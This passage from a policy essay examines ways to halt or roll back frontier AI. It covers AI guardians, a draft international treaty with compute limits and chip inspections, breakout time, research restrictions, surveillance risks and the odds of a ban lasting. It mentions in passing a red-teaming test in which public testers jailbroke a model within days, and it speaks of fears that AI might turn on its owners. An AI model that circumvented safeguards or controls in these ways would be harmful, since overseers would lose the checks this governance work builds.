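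The builders could settle for an AI that only monitors chips and reports to governments. Its mistakes would do less harm, and it might be easier to align because it would need fewer abilities, but it would depend on governments to act on its reports. Goertzel's version is meant to help run the world, so its builders would have to solve most of the alignment problem first. If they could do that, they would have less need to hold AI back.

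Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, brings in an AI guardian only at the end. In it, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly under joint supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two countries might hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI in about 2040, once they are very certain that it is aligned. Human leaders would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. People would study and test AI for years before trusting it with this role, whereas after a rollback they would have to trust the guardian from the first day.

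### A guardian that leaves

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would have an AI demonstrate what a dangerous AI could do, without harming anyone, and then shut itself down. People would have to trust it for only a short time, and it would not rule anyone. For the demonstration to be convincing, the AI would still have to be capable of great harm, and it would have to be aligned well enough not to cause any. Someone would also have to erase its weights, or another person could restart it.

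A demonstration of the danger would probably not keep people from building dangerous AI. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American atomic bomb project, led by James Franck, urged their government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, hoping this would help bring about international control of nuclear weapons. The government bombed two Japanese cities instead, which showed the danger far more clearly than a test in a desert could have. Yet the great powers failed to agree on international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and fear may be part of the reason, but it did not stop governments from building them.

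Leaders might be more cautious about AI if they believed it would turn on its owners. But an AI that harms no one and shuts down on schedule may convince them that its owners can control it, and would also prove that such an AI can be built.

Governments sometimes respond quickly to signs of danger. In 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model because it feared that hackers and terrorists would use it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It lifted the ban after Anthropic promised to add safeguards. The ban was brief and covered one model, whereas a rollback would require every country to show restraint for decades.

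If an AI destroyed chips before it left, people would have about nine months to organise before the stock of chips recovered, or perhaps five to ten years if the factories were gone too. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to conclude START, their 1991 nuclear weapons treaty, so governments would do well to work out the terms of an agreement before any rollback.

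### An agreement between governments

Scher and colleagues published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, which is closer to a pause than a rollback, but governments could use the same rules and inspectors after a rollback. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would keep registers of chips and coordinate inspections.

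| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
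| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The limit of 10²⁴ training operations is slightly below what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set a separate limit for older models because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but might be able to stop large modifications.

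The cluster limit slows any secret attempt to break the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical 8-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many H100s. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate sites with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to search for these through sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblower reports. They would have 120 days to move all clusters covered by the rules into declared sites.

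Inspectors would then check whether the chips there were training new models or only running old ones. They would need physical access at first, because chips that governments could securely monitor from a distance may be two to five years away. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do.

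If a country broke the rules, the others could demand an explanation within five days, require more monitoring or impose sanctions. MIRI explains that the draft also permits cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, in an emergency or when other measures have failed. The attackers would have to give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stopped.

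These measures would be easier to use against a small country than against China or the United States. The draft requires the Executive Council's members to agree before a short-notice inspection can go ahead, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, though it would probably treat the refusal as a warning.

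No government has adopted a plan like this, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government introduced narrower rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and certify that those customers can protect the chips from theft. But these rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

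Diplomacy has not come close to producing a halt in AI development. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that French-led talks among advanced economies dealt with child safety, supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade.

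### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long an actor needs to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. An agreement can prevent a breakout only if the other parties can discover it, decide what to do and stop it within that time.

Breakout time is short while large numbers of chips exist. In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 29 days. Other governments would know immediately that something was wrong, but they would have only a month to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. If the chips and factories were gone, they would probably have years.

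Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because governments are more likely to agree to monitoring than to destruction. Gathering the chips in a few places would also make it easier to disable them in an emergency. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the others could use this time to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government that wanted to win a race might ignore the notice period.

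Leaving the legal chips running also makes hidden ones less dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. But if everyone else had destroyed their chips, those 300,000 would be the most powerful AI cluster in the world, able to complete the 10²⁶-operation run in about ten days. A rollback would therefore need a more thorough search than an agreement to monitor chips would.

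The legal chips would also be a hardware overhang if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder". It also suggests a version of Plan A that would limit the amount of computing power more and the methods less.

A growing stock of chips can undermine an agreement even if everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months ahead in AI. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it learns mostly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. In the model, both countries' computing power doubles every six months. After two years of this growth, the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months, leaving the leader far less time to discover a secret project and respond.

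In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. With less warning, both countries would have to spend more on monitoring than they gain from cooperating. The catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed the inputs and does not offer the results as a forecast. But the example gives a good reason to limit chip production as well as training, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. If a rollback had destroyed the factories, computing power would grow very little until people rebuilt them.

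### Why research would have to stop too

If training methods kept improving, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a training run that takes 29,000 H100s today would need only 16 in just under seven years. In a little over ten years, it would need a third of an H100, about the speed of one top gaming card. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the run would need 16 H100s in about 3.3 years and a third of one in about 4.9 years.

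These figures probably overstate the danger, since small training runs may gain less from new methods and gaming cards have limited memory. Still, if progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone saved as much computing power as about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might not need specialised chips at all, in which case counting chips would achieve little.

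Their draft would therefore restrict research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips and on training across scattered machines. Researchers could still develop AI for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Article VIII of a related treaty text, from *If Anyone Builds It*, also covers training methods for consumer hardware and approaches to AI other than machine learning.

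Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would have each country set up an agency to enforce the rules. The agency would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish forbidden work, and give people a secure way to report dangerous discoveries they made by accident. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in medium-sized training runs, because such methods would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. This check would not detect a project that stayed entirely hidden.

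Plan A, by contrast, would slow the improvement of methods only where this is easy, because stopping it completely might require authoritarian measures. Companies would publish the research behind their models so that others could keep up. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports such openness as a way for people to learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. But published research would also help anyone with hidden chips, so Plan A has to achieve its aims within a decade or two. A rollback meant to last longer would need much stricter limits on research.

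### Surveillance and political power

A government that monitors data centres and tracks researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the current course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit the risk of abuse, they suggest control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since the surveillance would start immediately.

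Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A against the same objection. The plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. The article compares this to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors and patients but have not created a police state. The blogger guesses that the chip industry would go from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. But the article concedes that Plan A's post-2030 ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

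People could keep their phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, and Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody could organise this secretly. If production of these devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require designs that cannot train AI.

This is a good answer for chips, but only if dangerous AI continues to need a great deal of computing power. If methods improved threefold a year, a system that needed 5 per cent of the world's devices would need only about 0.02 per cent five years later. The comparison with Xanax also does not fit limits on research, because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count pills in a pharmacy.

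In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would destroy civilisation by default. If almost anyone could use such a technology, he argues, ordinary policing would come too late, and authorities would have to stop people before they acted. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. If an ordinary computer could one day train a dangerous AI, enforcing a ban might require similar surveillance.

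Bostrom warns that this kind of surveillance could also make tyranny easier. The economist Bryan Caplan described that danger in 2008, arguing that totalitarian governments have weakened partly because their leaders changed and partly because their citizens could see freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, and if technology also helped its leaders stay in power, it might last for a very long time. Bostrom's argument for surveillance is also hard to limit, because nobody can prove that the next invention will not be a black ball. Limits on research are partly meant to avoid the need for such surveillance, by ensuring that dangerous AI continues to require hardware that inspectors can find.

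### The odds over thirty years

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If the chance that someone secretly rebuilds dangerous AI in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance that nobody does so in *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2 per cent yearly risk, the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent.

| Yearly risk | No rebuild in 10 years | In 30 years | In 50 years |
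|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |

A yearly risk of 2 per cent is not especially pessimistic. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone starts a serious secret project, and inspectors stop four out of five such projects in time, the yearly risk is 2 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of going 30 years without missing one, inspectors would have to stop about 29 out of 30.

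The annual risk would also change over time. It might rise as methods improved, factories returned and people forgot why they had accepted the ban, or fall as inspections improved and practical skills were lost. If it started at 2 per cent and grew by a twentieth each year, the ban's chance of lasting 30 years would fall to about 26 per cent. If it shrank by a twentieth each year instead, that chance would rise to about 73 per cent.

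These calculations leave out the risk that governments openly abandon the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. If open collapse were a separate risk of 3 per cent a year, the agreement's chance of lasting 30 years would fall from 55 to about 22 per cent.

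A secret rebuild would not necessarily end in disaster, since other countries might discover it before anyone used the AI, or its builders might have aligned it. Even a ban that eventually fails could be useful if people have made enough progress on safety by then.

### What the time is for, and what would end the restrictions

Scher and colleagues want the time mainly for alignment research. They think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for a halt that could last decades. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Under Plan A, AI systems as capable as the best human experts would do much of the alignment research inside guarded data centres. Researchers could not use such systems after a rollback that had removed them, so they would probably need more time.

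Few earlier agreements offer a model for ending the restrictions. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for declaring that it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could prepare to resume on that date. A long period without serious AI accidents would be little evidence that more powerful future models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

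Technical progress would be a more accurate guide, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A council of experts could weigh many kinds of evidence, but governments might disagree with its conclusions or care about different risks.

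Finke therefore recommends restrictions for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Each government could also withdraw in exceptional circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes the withdrawal option only because he assumes a country outside the agreement might catch up.

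This timetable could be dangerous after a rollback that destroyed the chip factories, because the first new factories might start production just as the agreement ended. Governments could instead decide to keep the restrictions until they all agree to relax them. But then a single country could keep the restrictions in force after AI had become safe, and others might refuse to sign for that reason.
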